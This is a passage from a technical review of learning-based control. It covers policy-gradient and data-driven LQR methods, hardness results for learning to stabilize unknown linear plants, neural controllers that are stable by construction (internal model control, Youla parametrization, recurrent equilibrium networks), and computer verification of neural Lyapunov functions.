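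The theorem for estimated gradients therefore also requires the number of trials, their length and 1/r to be large enough, with minimum values that depend on the unknown plant and the starting cost. Even then, the conclusion holds only with a probability above 1 − exp(−d), where d is the number of states. This lower bound is 99.995 per cent for ten states but only 63 per cent for one.

Each trial starts from a new random state, as in a simulator, so the method does not model a plant that runs continuously while its controller changes.

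### Updating the gain while the plant runs

*Data-Enabled Policy Optimization for Direct Adaptive Learning of the LQR* (Zhao, Dörfler and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why trial-based gradients are poorly suited to continuous operation. The cost of a gain is known only after a whole trial, the trial must be long to be accurate, and the learner needs a great many trials.

The DeePO method takes one gradient step after every measurement. It keeps running averages of the products of recorded states, inputs and next states. These averages contain the same information about the plant as a least-squares estimate of A and B, and they use a fixed amount of memory however long the run. DeePO expresses the gain in terms of the averages, so it can calculate the gradient of the estimated cost from a formula, without extra trials. If the inputs are persistently exciting and the noise is bounded,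 the average excess cost over T steps is at most a term that shrinks like 1/√T plus a lasting error inversely proportional to the signal-to-noise ratio of the data.

This result shows that the controller improves, but not that the running loop stays stable. Zhao, Chiuso and Dörfler (2025) acknowledged this gap in *Policy Gradient Adaptive Control for the LQR* and closed it for linear plants. They begin with a batch of recorded data and a stabilizing gain, and add a probing signal to every input. If the step size is small enough, the size of the state is at most the sum of two terms. One is proportional to the size of the initial state and decays exponentially, and the other depends on the probing signal and the noise. This bound holds during learning, while the gain is changing. The state doesn't settle exactly at zero because the probing continues throughout.

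The proof uses a condition called sequential stability. For every stable closed-loop matrix, there are coordinates in which each step multiplies the state's size by a fixed factor below 1, such as 0.9. Changing the gain changes these coordinates, and the state may be larger when measured in the new ones. If that increase is at most 5 per cent per step, each step still multiplies the state's size by at most 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945. Small gradient steps change the gain and the coordinates only slightly, whereas alternating between P and Q would more than double the measured size on average at each switch.

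Methods that recalculate the best gain whenever the estimate of the plant changes cannot rely on this, since a noisy estimate can make the gain jump. According to the 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues, such methods need a waiting time between changes and a safety mechanism in case the state diverges. *Biased Stochastic Gradient Descent under Local Geometry, with Application to Data-Driven LQR* (2026) makes the same comparison and proves that, under gradient updates from noisy and biased estimates, the mean square of the state stays bounded even if the gains never converge.

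Probing is necessary because the learner cannot identify the plant from data gathered under a fixed gain. Under u = −0.3x, the plants x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) and x(t+1) = 3.9x(t) + 10u(t) both become x(t+1) = 0.9x(t). A gain of 0.8 is nearly optimal for the first plant but makes the second unstable. *KL-Regularized Policy Iteration for Adaptive LQR* (2026) derives both the small steps and the probing from a single rule. The controller chooses its actions at random around a mean, and each update carries a penalty for moving far from the previous distribution of actions. The penalty keeps successive gains close together, and the remaining randomness provides the probing.

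### From power grids to a bicycle

Zhao, Leng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Adaptive Control of Grid-Connected Power Converters via Output-Feedback Data-Enabled Policy Optimization*, tested DeePO in simulation on the electronics that connect power sources to the grid, which can become unstable when they interact with a changing grid. *Data-driven online control for real-time optimal economic dispatch and temperature regulation* (2026) applies the method to district heating, but its analysis assumes that the states and inputs stay bounded, so it isn't evidence that learning keeps them bounded.

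Persson, Zhao and colleagues were the first to implement DeePO on real hardware, in *An Adaptive Data-Enabled Policy Optimization Approach for Autonomous Bicycle Control*. They used a riderless bicycle that balances by steering and ran it at about 8 kilometres per hour, a speed at which it falls over without control. A conventional inner controller, based on a simple model of the bicycle, kept it upright, and DeePO added a correction to the steering command, much as Kretchmar's network did. With the correction, the bicycle followed its target lean angle and lean rate more precisely than with the inner controller alone. DeePO also did better than a neural network trained in simulation for 5,000 episodes of up to ten seconds each.

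A bicycle is nonlinear and its surroundings change, so the team modified the method in four ways:

- They calculated the first gain from recorded data with an extra penalty that favours robust gains, because an ordinary calculation from limited data might not have stabilized the bicycle.
- They reduced the step size when the data were noisy.
- They provided for updating the gain less often than the sensors take measurements, to avoid reacting to noise.
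- They gave old data gradually less weight.

As a side effect, the last change makes the stored averages fade. Eventually the data no longer determine the gain, so a long run would need periodic resets. The experiments were short enough not to need them.

The stability argument for the bicycle is weaker than the theorem for linear plants. It treats everything the linear model leaves out as a disturbance, which is bounded as long as the bicycle leans less than 30 degrees and steers less than 45 degrees. But the bicycle stays within those limits only if the controller works, so the argument assumes part of what it needs to prove. The experiments are good evidence that small online updates can improve a controller on an unstable machine when another controller already stabilizes it, but they provide no evidence about learning to balance from scratch.

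### The first action on an unknown plant

Chen and Hazan (2020) point out in *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems* that nearly all methods for learning to control a linear plant assume a stabilizing controller at the start. Fazel and colleagues suspect that any local search method needs one. Near an unstable gain, the cost is infinite in every direction, so the search has no gradient to follow.

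Suppose a learner controls the plant x(t+1) = 2x(t) + bu(t), starting from x(0) = 1, and knows only that b is either 1 or −1. Its first action u takes the state to 2 + u if b = 1 and to 2 − u if b = −1. At least one of these has a magnitude of 2 or more, so no first action is guaranteed to keep the state from doubling.

The state can stop growing after one step. If the first action is 0.01, the next state is 2.01 or 1.99, which reveals b, and the second action can bring the state to zero. If the learner always makes its test action one hundredth of the current state, the state never exceeds 2.01 times its starting value before going to zero. The loop including the learning is therefore asymptotically stable, although the first controller would have been unstable if it had never been updated. Noise requires a larger test action. With an unknown disturbance of up to 1 at each step, the test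 action must exceed 1 to guarantee that a single observation reveals the sign of b.

A hundred separate copies of this plant would be no harder than one, since the learner could test all the inputs at once. The problem becomes much harder when many states affect one another in unknown ways, or when the input reaches some states only indirectly.

### Costs that grow exponentially with dimension

Chen and Hazan proved that every learning algorithm, including randomized ones, does badly on some plant of the first kind. Their plant is x(t+1) = Ax(t) + u(t), where A is a random d-by-d matrix that the learner does not know. It has no noise and one input for each state variable. Anyone who knew A could bring the state to zero in one step by setting u(t) = −Ax(t).

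At each step, the learner observes how A acts on at most two new directions, those of the current state and the current input. After d/8 steps, it knows the effect of A on at most a quarter of all directions. The next state always has a part that depends on the rest of A, which the learner can't predict and therefore can't cancel. With high probability, the squared length of this part at least doubles at every step, so after d/8 steps the squared length of the state is at least 2^(d/8 − 1). For d = 800, the length of the state grows by a factor of at least about 800 trillion in the first 100 steps.

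They also give an algorithm that nearly matches this bound. It sends a pulse into one input, waits while the effect spreads through the plant, then sends a larger pulse into the next input, and so on. Each pulse is large enough to swamp everything left over from before. From the responses, the algorithm estimates A and B, calculates a stabilizing gain, and uses it to bring the state back down from an exponentially large value. Reaching such a value would destroy most real equipment. Chen and Hazan leave open whether a learner could stabilize the system with inputs that are not exponentially large.

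In *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022) studied how many measurements a learner needs to identify a stabilizing gain when the input acts indirectly on the plant. The state of their plants does not grow exponentially on its own, so waiting for more measurements is less dangerous than in Chen and Hazan's example.

The hard case is a chain of states. The input drives the last state, each state drives the one before it, and each link passes on only a fraction μ of the signal. The first state neither grows nor decays by itself, and random noise disturbs it at every step. The plant is one of two that differ only in whether the second state pushes the first one up or down, and a gain that stabilizes one plant destabilizes the other. The learner therefore has to find out the sign, as in the example with b, but a test signal is far weaker than the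 noise by the time it reaches the first state.

If the inputs and the noise both have an average power of 1, the theorem requires at least

N ≥ ½ · (1/μ)^(2κ−2) · ((1 − μ)/μ)² · ln(1/(3δ))

measurements for a failure probability of at most δ. Here κ is the controllability index, the number of steps an input needs before it can influence every state. For the chain, κ is the number of states. With μ = 0.5 and a failure probability of 5 per cent, a chain of five states needs at least 243 measurements, and one of ten states needs about 249,000. Meanwhile, the noise moves the first state in a random walk. After 249,000 steps it is typically about 500 times as far from zero as one step of noise would put it.

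Tsiamis and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the number of measurements that is exponential in κ, assuming no link is weaker than a known limit. Even for a large plant, therefore, the number of measurements grows only polynomially with the number of states if the inputs reach every state within a few steps. Chen and Hazan's plant has a κ of 1, and a learner needs only about as many measurements as there are states to identify it. Its control cost is exponential because the state grows while the learner collects measurements.

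In the chain, the learner fails because it cannot identify the plant. Tsiamis and colleagues left open whether learning to stabilize a plant could be as hard when noise excites every state and makes the plant easy to identify. *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (2023) shows that it can, by constructing plants that are easy to identify but still require a number of measurements that grows exponentially with dimension before a learner can stabilize them. A model with small errors may therefore still not be accurate enough to design a stabilizing controller.

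### Discount annealing

Policy gradient can start from an unstable controller if the learner temporarily changes the cost. *Stabilizing Dynamical Systems via Policy Gradient Methods* (2021) multiplies the cost at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. If γ is small enough, γ^t shrinks faster than the cost at each step grows, so even a controller that does nothing has a finite total cost. Policy gradient can then use the gradient of that total to improve the controller's gain. The learner then raises γ and repeats the process until γ reaches 1. The paper calls this method discount annealing.

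For the plant x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) with unit costs, doing nothing has a finite cost when γ is below 0.25. Three stages are enough:

| Discount factor γ | Best gain k | The loop multiplies the state by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.618 | 1.382 |
| 0.5 | 1.281 | 0.719 |
| 1 | 1.618 | 0.382 |

The first gain does not stabilize the plant, but it slows the growth enough for the cost to be finite at γ = 0.5. The second gain stabilizes the plant, and the third is the ordinary LQR optimum. The paper proves that the procedure ends with an exponentially stabilizing gain for every linear plant that has one, if the cost and gradient estimates are accurate enough. How fast the learner can raise γ depends on the unknown plant.

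Discounting changes the cost but not the plant. Measuring the cost of doing nothing at γ = 0.2 to within 1 per cent takes a trial of about 21 steps, and by then the state has doubled 21 times, to about two million times its starting value. Discount annealing therefore suits a simulator, or a plant that someone can stop and reset after a short trial. It guarantees frozen stability of the final controller but gives no guarantee about the trials that lead to it.

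### Nussbaum's gain and the stability that survives

Without a stabilizing initial controller, frozen stability at every stage is impossible, because the first controller lacks it. A weaker form of stability during learning is still possible, in which the state stays bounded and goes to zero from every initial state, but no one can say in advance how large it will become. The one-gain law dk/dt = x² has this property for a plant whose growth rate is unknown, but it assumes that the designer knows the sign of the control effect. In 1983 the mathematician Roger Nussbaum showed that such a law can work without this assumption, which some control theorists in the early 1980s had suspected was impossible.

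Consider dx/dt = ax + bu, where both a and b are unknown and b may have either sign. One controller of Nussbaum's type is

u = N(k)·x, with N(k) = k²·cos k and dk/dt = x²

As k rises, N(k) swings between positive and negative values, and each swing is larger than the last. The controller therefore tries one sign, then the other, with increasing strength. The proof again follows x². Its rate of change is 2(a + bN(k))x², and since x² is dk/dt, integrating gives

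x² = x(0)² + 2a(k − k(0)) + 2b·∫N(s)ds

where the integral runs from k(0) to k. If k grew without limit, the integral would swing ever more widely in both directions, roughly between −k² and k². It would eventually outweigh the other terms and make the right-hand side negative, whatever the sign of b. But x² cannot be negative, so k must stop at some finite value. The integral of x² over the whole run is then finite, and x goes to zero.

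With a = 1, x(0) = 1 and k(0) = 0, the state peaks at about 2.3 and k ends near 2.8 if b = 1. If b = −1, the state peaks at about 7.1 and k ends near 6.1. Under the law with a known sign, the state peaked at 1.41 on the same plant.

Disturbances are also more dangerous here than under the original law. A constant disturbance of 0.5 again makes k drift upwards, but a larger k no longer always stabilizes the system. With b = 1, k reaches about 4.7 after eight or nine minutes of accurate control, and N(k) then changes to the wrong sign. The state grows to about 13 before k has risen far enough for the sign to change back. The drift then resumes, and each later burst is larger. A dead zone of ±0.1 would stop the drift before the first burst but leave a small lasting error, as dead zones usually do.

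## Neural controllers that are stable by construction

Policy gradient keeps a loop stable by taking small steps inside the set of stabilizing gains, without knowing exactly where that set ends. Another approach is to write the controller so that every value of its weights gives a stable loop. The learner can then use any objective, algorithm or step size without risking instability, though poor choices still give poor control. This approach requires a model of the plant, and the plant must either be stable by itself or have a fixed base controller that stabilizes it.

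### Reacting only to disturbances

Suppose the plant is x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) + w(t+1), where w is an unpredictable disturbance. The starting state counts as the first disturbance, so w(0) = x(0). Ordinary feedback u = θx stabilizes this plant only if θ is between −1.5 and 0.5.

The controller can instead predict each state with its own copy of the plant's equation, and subtract the prediction from the measurement:

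ŵ(t) = x(t) − 0.5x(t−1) − u(t−1)

If the model is exact, ŵ equals w regardless of the controller's earlier actions. The control law u = θŵ then responds only to the disturbance, and every θ gives a stable loop. With θ = 10, a starting state of 1 and no later disturbance, the state jumps to 10.5 and then halves at every step. With the control law u = 10x instead, the state would grow by a factor of 10.5 at every step. The best choice, θ = −0.5, brings the state to zero in one step.

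Engineers call this arrangement internal model control. Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate (2024), in *Learning to Boost the Performance of Stable Nonlinear Systems*, prove a general version for nonlinear plants, in which a neural network M replaces θ and may use all past values of ŵ. Since ŵ equals w, the network's output never affects its own input. The loop becomes a chain that runs from the disturbance through the network to the plant, and a chain of components with finite gain always has finite gain. If the plant's gain is 5 and the network's is 3, the state is at most 5 × (3 + 1) = 20 times as large as the disturbance, measured over the whole run. (The 1 is there because the disturbance also reaches the plant directly.)

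The converse holds too. Take any controller that keeps the plant stable, and let M be the map from disturbances to that controller's outputs. Internal model control with this M gives exactly the same behaviour, so the method does not exclude any stabilizing controller. In the example, u = −kx becomes

u(t) = −k·[w(t) + (0.5 − k)·w(t−1) + (0.5 − k)²·w(t−2) + …]

and for any nonzero k the coefficients fade exactly when k stabilizes the plant. Rewriting the controller in this way also makes the search easier. The average of two stabilizing gains can be unstable, but the average of two maps with finite gain always has finite gain.

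### The Youla parametrization

Youla and colleagues published a result of this kind for linear plants in 1976, and Kučera found it at about the same time. The Youla parametrization starts from one stabilizing controller and expresses every other stabilizing controller as that one plus a correction from a stable system Q. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for nonlinear plants whose sensors measure only part of the state. An observer, a program that estimates the full state from the measurements, predicts the next measurement. Q receives the difference between the prediction and the actual measurement.

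Control theorists have had nonlinear versions since the 1980s. *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses* (2024), a review, remarks that they were never widely used on real systems. Some defined the controller through the inverse of a nonlinear system, which made the controller hard to optimize. Designers also lacked a large family of guaranteed-stable nonlinear systems that a computer could search freely.

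### Networks that cannot exceed a set gain

A single memory unit shows how to build such a family. Let ξ(t) = aξ(t−1) + ŵ(t) and u(t) = cξ(t). The gain is |c|/(1 − |a|) if a lies between −1 and 1, and infinite otherwise. Instead of adjusting a and c directly, the learner adjusts two other numbers, α and β, and sets

a = tanh α and c = γ(1 − |a|)·tanh β

The gain is then γ·|tanh β|, which is below γ for every α and β. For example, the gain is 2.89 when γ = 3, α = 1 and β = 2.

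Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, do the same for a much larger class. Leaving out constant terms, a recurrent equilibrium network (REN) computes

ξ(t+1) = Aξ(t) + B₁σ(v(t)) + B₂ŵ(t)

v(t) = C₁ξ(t) + D₁₁σ(v(t)) + D₁₂ŵ(t)

u(t) = C₂ξ(t) + D₂₁σ(v(t)) + D₂₂ŵ(t)

where ξ is the network's memory and σ is a function such as tanh, whose slope stays between 0 and 1. The network is contracting if two copies with the same input but different starting memories converge exponentially. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) gives a sufficient condition, which is that a certain matrix built from the weights is positive definite. A REN satisfies this condition without any checking. The learner adjusts an arbitrary matrix X, and the program forms XᵀX + εI, which is positive definite for every X if ε is positive. It then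 calculates the weights from the blocks of this matrix. A similar construction keeps the gain below a chosen number. Kretchmar's method had to stop a weight at the edge of its certified range, but X has no range to leave.

Because v(t) appears on both sides of the second equation, the program has to solve it for v(t) at every time step. Designers often avoid this by choosing D₁₁ so that each unit depends only on the ones before it. Training on long runs is still slow, because a REN must process the time steps in order. *Free Parametrization of L_2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control* (Zakwan, Massai and colleagues, 2026) presents a network whose memory is linear, so a computer can process many time steps in parallel. The network's gain also stays within a set limit for all parameter values.

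They combine this network with the small-gain theorem, which guarantees a stable loop if the plant's gain times the controller's gain is below 1. This doesn't require a detailed model, but it limits the controller's gain. If the plant's gain is 5, the controller's must be below 0.2, whereas internal model control with an exact model allows any finite gain.

### Stopping the training at any point

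Every set of weights gives a stabilizing controller, so training can stop at any moment without losing stability. Furieri and colleagues tested this on two simulated vehicles that had to pass between obstacles without colliding. They stopped training after 25, 50 and 75 per cent of its planned length. The paths were not yet optimal, but the loop was stable each time.

The guarantee also holds beyond the length of the training runs. Barbara and colleagues trained controllers on simulated runs of 100 seconds, for a plant whose best controller is very close to instability. They compared a REN in the Youla arrangement with one that added corrections based directly on the measurements, as Kretchmar's network did. The second became unstable at times during training, and some of its later versions performed better than the base controller over 100 seconds but diverged in longer runs. The Youla version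 stayed stable throughout.

In another test, the cost function penalized only control effort. Doing nothing would have minimized the cost but made the loop unstable. The Youla version reduced the cost substantially while keeping the loop stable.

### Why replacing a controller is a separate problem

Each theorem assumes that the network's weights stay fixed for the whole run, so these results establish frozen stability at every stage of training. With an exact model, a learner could safely change θ in u = θŵ at every step, as long as θ stayed bounded, because the state would still not enter the controller. But if the network has memory and the learner changes the weights without resetting that memory, the memory may grow, as the state did when a learner alternated between two stable matrices.

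Clearing the memory prevents this, but the new network then needs the plant's current state. In *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps*, Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate supply that state as the network's first input, as if a disturbance had just put the plant there. This reintroduces feedback from the state each time the network is replaced.

In the first example, suppose an operator replaces the controller u = 10ŵ with an identical copy at every step. Each copy treats the current state as a new disturbance, so the control law becomes u = 10x and the state grows by a factor of 10.5 per step. The state grows by 31 per cent between replacements if they are four steps apart, but shrinks by 34 per cent if they are five steps apart.

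One solution is therefore to wait long enough between switches. *Stabilization of uncertain linear dynamics* (2023) gives the usual condition. If the state under each controller stays below C·e^(−μt) times its starting size, switching is safe when at least log(C)/μ units of time pass between switches. In the example, C is 21 and μ is log 2, so the wait must exceed 4.4 steps.

### A budget for each replacement

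Saccani and colleagues use a condition on the state instead of a waiting time. Replacement number i is allowed if

plant gain × (controller gain + 1) × |x| ≤ r(i)

where the controller gain is that of the new network, |x| is the size of the state at that moment, and r(i) is a budget that the designer sets in advance. All the networks must also respect one common limit on their gain. With a plant gain of 5, a controller gain of 3 and a budget of 0.4, the state must be no larger than 0.4/20 = 0.02. If the budget halves each time, the fifth budget is 0.025, and the state must be within 0.00125.

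The proof treats each period between replacements as a new run. The plant starts from x, and the network receives x followed by the disturbances. By the chain argument, the size of the state over the period is at most 20 times |x| plus 20 times the size of the disturbances. The rule limits the first term to the budget r(i), so each replacement adds at most r(i) to the bound.

Whether the budgets must shrink depends on how the designer measures size. One common measure, the square root of the sum of squares over the whole run, is finite only if the state goes to zero. With unlimited replacements, guaranteeing a finite value requires the squares of the budgets to have a finite sum. Budgets that start at 0.4 and halve with each replacement contribute at most 0.46 in total, and budgets proportional to 1/i also meet the requirement. A constant budget of 0.4 contributes 4 after a hundred replacements,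 and the total grows without limit.

A constant budget is enough if the number of replacements is finite, or if the designer wants only a bound on the largest value of the state. Such a bound suits a plant with continual disturbances, because its state never settles exactly at zero. For this case, Saccani and colleagues also show how to make the effect of the starting state fade, using a budget with one part that shrinks to zero and another proportional to the largest disturbance.

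Continual disturbances can still block replacements. If the disturbances usually keep the state near 0.1, it will rarely come within the replacement threshold of 0.02. A constant budget of 4 would raise the threshold to 0.2, but the guaranteed bound on the state would then be 4 + 20 × 0.1 = 6. When a replacement is blocked, the old controller keeps running, so the loop stays stable but stops adapting.

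Saccani and colleagues propose two ways to apply the rule. The first tries to replace the network at fixed intervals and limits the new network's gain according to the current state. With a plant gain of 5 and a budget of 0.4, the limit is 3 if the state is 0.02 and 1 if it is 0.04, and no replacement is possible at 0.08 or above. The second fixes the gain limit and replaces the network only when the state is small enough. Neither requires a minimum time between replacements, and the optimizer does not have to finish, because stability depends only on the gain.

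### Two simulated tests

In the first benchmark, two vehicles again pass through a narrow gap. The online controller attempted an update every two steps, or 0.1 seconds, and optimized over the next 25 steps. The fixed controller of Furieri and colleagues, used for comparison, was trained in advance over all 100 steps of the task. Over 50 runs, the online controller's average cost was 35.1 per cent lower than the fixed controller's. It was 40.3 per cent lower when the vehicles were disturbed by sudden pushes that were not part of the fixed controller's training.

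In the second benchmark, one vehicle followed a circular path for 300 steps while avoiding two moving obstacles. The online controller attempted an update at every step. Over 50 runs, its cost was lower and less variable than that of either the fixed controller or a naive online planner, which recalculated a sequence of inputs at every step without allowing for later corrections. The paper shows these costs only in plots, so the size of the improvement is unclear. All three methods optimized over just 10 steps, which may have put the fixed controller at a disadvantage.

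These tests are good evidence that adapting during operation improves performance. They are weaker evidence that the rule is needed, because neither benchmark included the same neural controller updated without the rule.

### Errors in the model

Internal model control depends on an accurate model. Suppose the true plant in the first example is x(t+1) = 0.6x(t) + u(t), but the controller still uses a coefficient of 0.5. The reconstructed disturbance then contains the term 0.1x(t−1), so the controller's output depends on the state again. With θ = 10, the state eventually grows by 34 per cent per step. The loop is stable only if θ is between −10 and 4.

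Furieri and colleagues prove that the loop remains stable if

controller gain < 1 / [error gain × (plant gain + 1)]

where the error gain measures the difference between the model and the plant. In the example, the plant's gain is 2.5 and the error gain is 0.1, so the limit on the size of θ is 2.86. This is safe but excludes many values that would also work. As the error gain goes to zero, the limit disappears. The condition can cover neglected dynamics such as an actuator lag, provided their effect has finite gain, but a large error leaves little room for learning.

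The condition is also difficult to check. The trained controller remained stable when Furieri and colleagues changed the vehicles' mass by 10 per cent in either direction. However, they say that calculating a bound on the error gain is cumbersome for nonlinear plants in general. The replacement rule does not yet allow for model error, which Saccani and colleagues leave to future work. They calculate an upper bound on the plant's gain by assuming the least favourable friction. If such a bound is twice the true gain, the rule remains safe, but the state must be half as large as the true gain would require before a replacement.

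Barbara and colleagues show that the arrangement of the controller affects how tightly its network must be restricted to allow for errors in the model. They simulated a pole on a cart and let the pole's mass vary from 0.14 to 0.35 kilograms. To guarantee stability over this range, they limited how strongly the network's output could respond to changes in its input. The limit was 1.7 in the Youla arrangement, but only 0.15 when the network acted directly on the measurements. The fixed filter in front of the Youla network was also 20 times as strong, so the true difference was larger. The Youla controller performed nearly as well as the best conventional one, while the network acting directly on the measurements did much worse.

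In *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues (2026) reverse the Youla idea to learn a model of the plant instead of a controller. They start from a known controller that already stabilizes the unknown plant. Their model combines a copy of this controller with a trainable network of finite gain, so the controller stabilizes the model whatever the network's weights. The model can still represent an unstable plant. In their preferred method, every simulated training run also stays bounded, because the program trains the network on the excitation signal added to the control input.

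They tested this on the unstable plant x(t+1) = 3x(t) + tanh(x(t)) + u(t), with 40 training runs for each method. The controller that collected the data stabilized every model that their method produced. It failed to stabilize 2.5 per cent of the models from an ordinary network trained in a simulated loop, and 25 per cent of those from one trained directly on recorded inputs. The guarantee applies to that original controller, so a new controller designed from the model still needs its own protection against model error. The original controller must also have finite gain, which excludes one that accumulates error without limit.

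### Stable loops with large signals

A controller with finite gain can still allow large deviations. With a gain of 20, a harmless-looking disturbance could push an aircraft beyond its structural limits. In a further test by Furieri and colleagues, the vehicles were supposed to stay below a line. A stable controller trained without this requirement violated it 67.49 per cent of the time, and penalizing violations during training reduced this to 5.43 per cent. *Constrained Performance Boosting Control for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) adds limits on states and inputs to the design problem. *Learning stabilising policies for constrained nonlinear systems* (2025) limits the size of the learned correction so that it cannot overwhelm the stabilizing controller.

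A bounded loop also may not settle. Barbara and colleagues give the example x(t+1) = 0.5|x(t)| + u(t) + w(t), with an observer and a high-gain, memoryless correction. Under a constant disturbance of 2, the state would settle at 4 without the correction. With it, the loop settles near −1.4 from one starting point but cycles indefinitely through about 6.3, −0.9 and −9.3 from another. They prove that the distance between such a loop and its undisturbed path is bounded in proportion to the disturbance, but the bound may be large.

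### The stabilizing controller at the start

The most basic limit is that the plant must already be stable or stabilized, since the learner can improve a stable loop but cannot create one. *Online Learning for Supervisory Switching Control* (2026) handles the harder case, where the plant is not yet stabilized, by testing candidate controllers, some of which may destabilize the plant, until it identifies a suitable one. Its bound on the state grows exponentially with the length of the testing phase. If the worst combination of plant and controller can enlarge the state by half at every step, the bound after 50 steps exceeds a billion times the size of the disturbances.

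Changes to the plant can also invalidate an initial guarantee. *Distributed Performance Boosting through Neural Control for Plug-and-Play Networks* (2026) studies networks of connected systems that may gain or lose members. One of its designs limits the gain of the whole network for every value of the weights. After a change, a system needs a new gain limit only if its connections have changed enough to alter its local bounds.

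Other designers check the network after training instead of making it stable by construction. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, train a network to imitate a controller that plans ahead by solving an optimization problem at every step. Their proof of stability holds if the imitation error stays below a set limit. After training, they estimate the probability that the error stays below that limit along whole trajectories. If the probability is too low, they add data and train again.

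## Checking a neural controller's stability by computer

A designer can train an ordinary network, without building stability into its structure, and then have a computer try to prove that the finished control loop is stable. The proof again uses a Lyapunov function V, which must fall at every state in some region. Simulation cannot establish this because it tests only finitely many starting states.

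### Learning from counterexamples

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, combined a learner with a falsifier. The learner trains a neural network V and adjusts a controller at the same time. The controller starts as the best linear one for a linearized model of the plant, and in practice it almost always stays linear. The learner minimizes the average of

max(0, −V) + max(0, dV/dt) + V(0)²

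over a set of sampled states. The first term penalizes states where V is negative, the second penalizes states where V rises, and the third makes V zero at the equilibrium. The falsifier is a solver that searches the whole region for a state where V is not positive or does not fall. The learner adds any such state to its samples and trains again. The procedure ends when the solver proves that no such state exists.

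The plant x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + 0.5x(t)³ + u(t) from the first section shows how this works. Suppose the controller is u = −kx, V is fixed as x², and V must fall for every nonzero x from −1.2 to 1.2. Each step multiplies x by 1.5 − k + 0.5x², so this factor must stay between −1 and 1. With k = 1, the falsifier might return x = 1.1, where the factor is 1.105. The learner could respond by raising k to 1.15, which lowers the factor at that state to 0.955. The falsifier might then return x = 1.2, where the factor is still 1.07. With k = 1.3, the largest factor in the interval is 0.92, and the falsifier finds no counterexample.

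Only the last of these controllers is guaranteed to be stable over the whole interval. The one with k = 1.15 satisfied the condition at the sampled state, but the system diverges when it starts at 1.2. A counterexample does not prove that a controller is unstable either, because a different V might have worked. The intermediate controllers may therefore be stable or unstable, and there can be many of them. Chang and colleagues needed 430 iterations for an inverted pendulum and 4,000 for a two-link robot.

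For the pendulum, learning took 26 seconds and checking took 0.6 seconds. The two largest examples, with four and six states, used slightly relaxed conditions to avoid numerical trouble in the solver, so the two-state results are firmer. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, also found that the method does not force the controller to give the correct input at the equilibrium, so the intended resting point may not be an equilibrium. A solver can correctly verify every condition it is given without proving the loop stable, if the engineer has left out a necessary condition.

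### Four kinds of checker

Chang and colleagues used dReal, a satisfiability solver, which decides whether any real numbers satisfy a logical formula, in this case the formula for a violation. dReal allows a small numerical error, so a state it reports as a violation may only come close to being one, which at worst adds an unnecessary training sample. The error never hides a violation, so if dReal reports none, none exists. dReal can handle sines and tanh units, but only in a bounded region. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) point out in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* that global verification is undecidable for such functions. The problem is also NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly, and running times rise steeply with the size of the network.

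The sum-of-squares method is older and proves inequalities by algebra. For example, x² − 2x + 2 is positive everywhere because it equals (x − 1)² + 1. If V and its rate of fall can both be written in this form, the loop is stable. However, the method needs polynomials, and some stable polynomial systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function. The computation also grows quickly with the number of variables. Writing a polynomial of degree 8 as a sum of squares involves a matrix with 15 rows for two variables and 1,820 for twelve. Rounding errors can also invalidate the result. In Chang and colleagues' benchmarks, the sum-of-squares function passed dReal's complete check only for the pendulum.

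Mixed-integer programming suits networks made of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, divide the region into boxes and bound the plant's behaviour in each box by linear functions. They use these bounds to calculate an upper limit on the change in V over one step. If the limit is negative in every box, V falls throughout the region. If the linear bounds are loose, the check may fail even though V falls. A unit whose input stays between 2 and 5 is always on and easy to represent, but one whose input ranges from −1 to 3 needs a yes-or-no variable. Fifty such units have about 10¹⁵ combinations. Solvers can usually rule out most of them without trying each one, but Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*,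 notes that exact solutions are often too slow for networks of reasonable size. Mixed-integer programming also works when the plant model is a network, as in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021).

Bound propagation sends a whole box of states through the network at once and calculates limits on the output. Suppose the loop is x(t+1) = 0.5x(t), V is |x|, and x lies between 0.4 and 1. The next V is then at most 0.5 and the present V at least 0.4, so V could apparently rise by 0.1. This bound is too pessimistic because it pairs the next state from one end of the box with the present state from the other. Splitting the box at 0.7 solves the problem, since the calculated change is then at most −0.05 in the lower half and −0.2 in the upper half. Splitting boxes repeatedly in this way is called branch and bound. More advanced programs, such as α,β-CROWN, also carry linear formulas through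 the network, which preserves some of the connection between present and next state, and they run well on graphics processors.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, compared α,β-CROWN with an earlier mixed-integer checker on the same trained networks. α,β-CROWN took 129 seconds instead of 448 for a pole on a cart, and 217 instead of 1,935 for a six-state aircraft model. They also found that the earlier aircraft check had skipped parts of the region, so the aircraft comparison covers only speed. Neither approach has solved the problem of checking large networks. According to Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, solvers that work through combinations do not scale to large networks, while those that propagate bounds lose too much precision. Their own method splits both the network's units and the bounds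 on the plant.

### The neighbourhood that the checkers leave out

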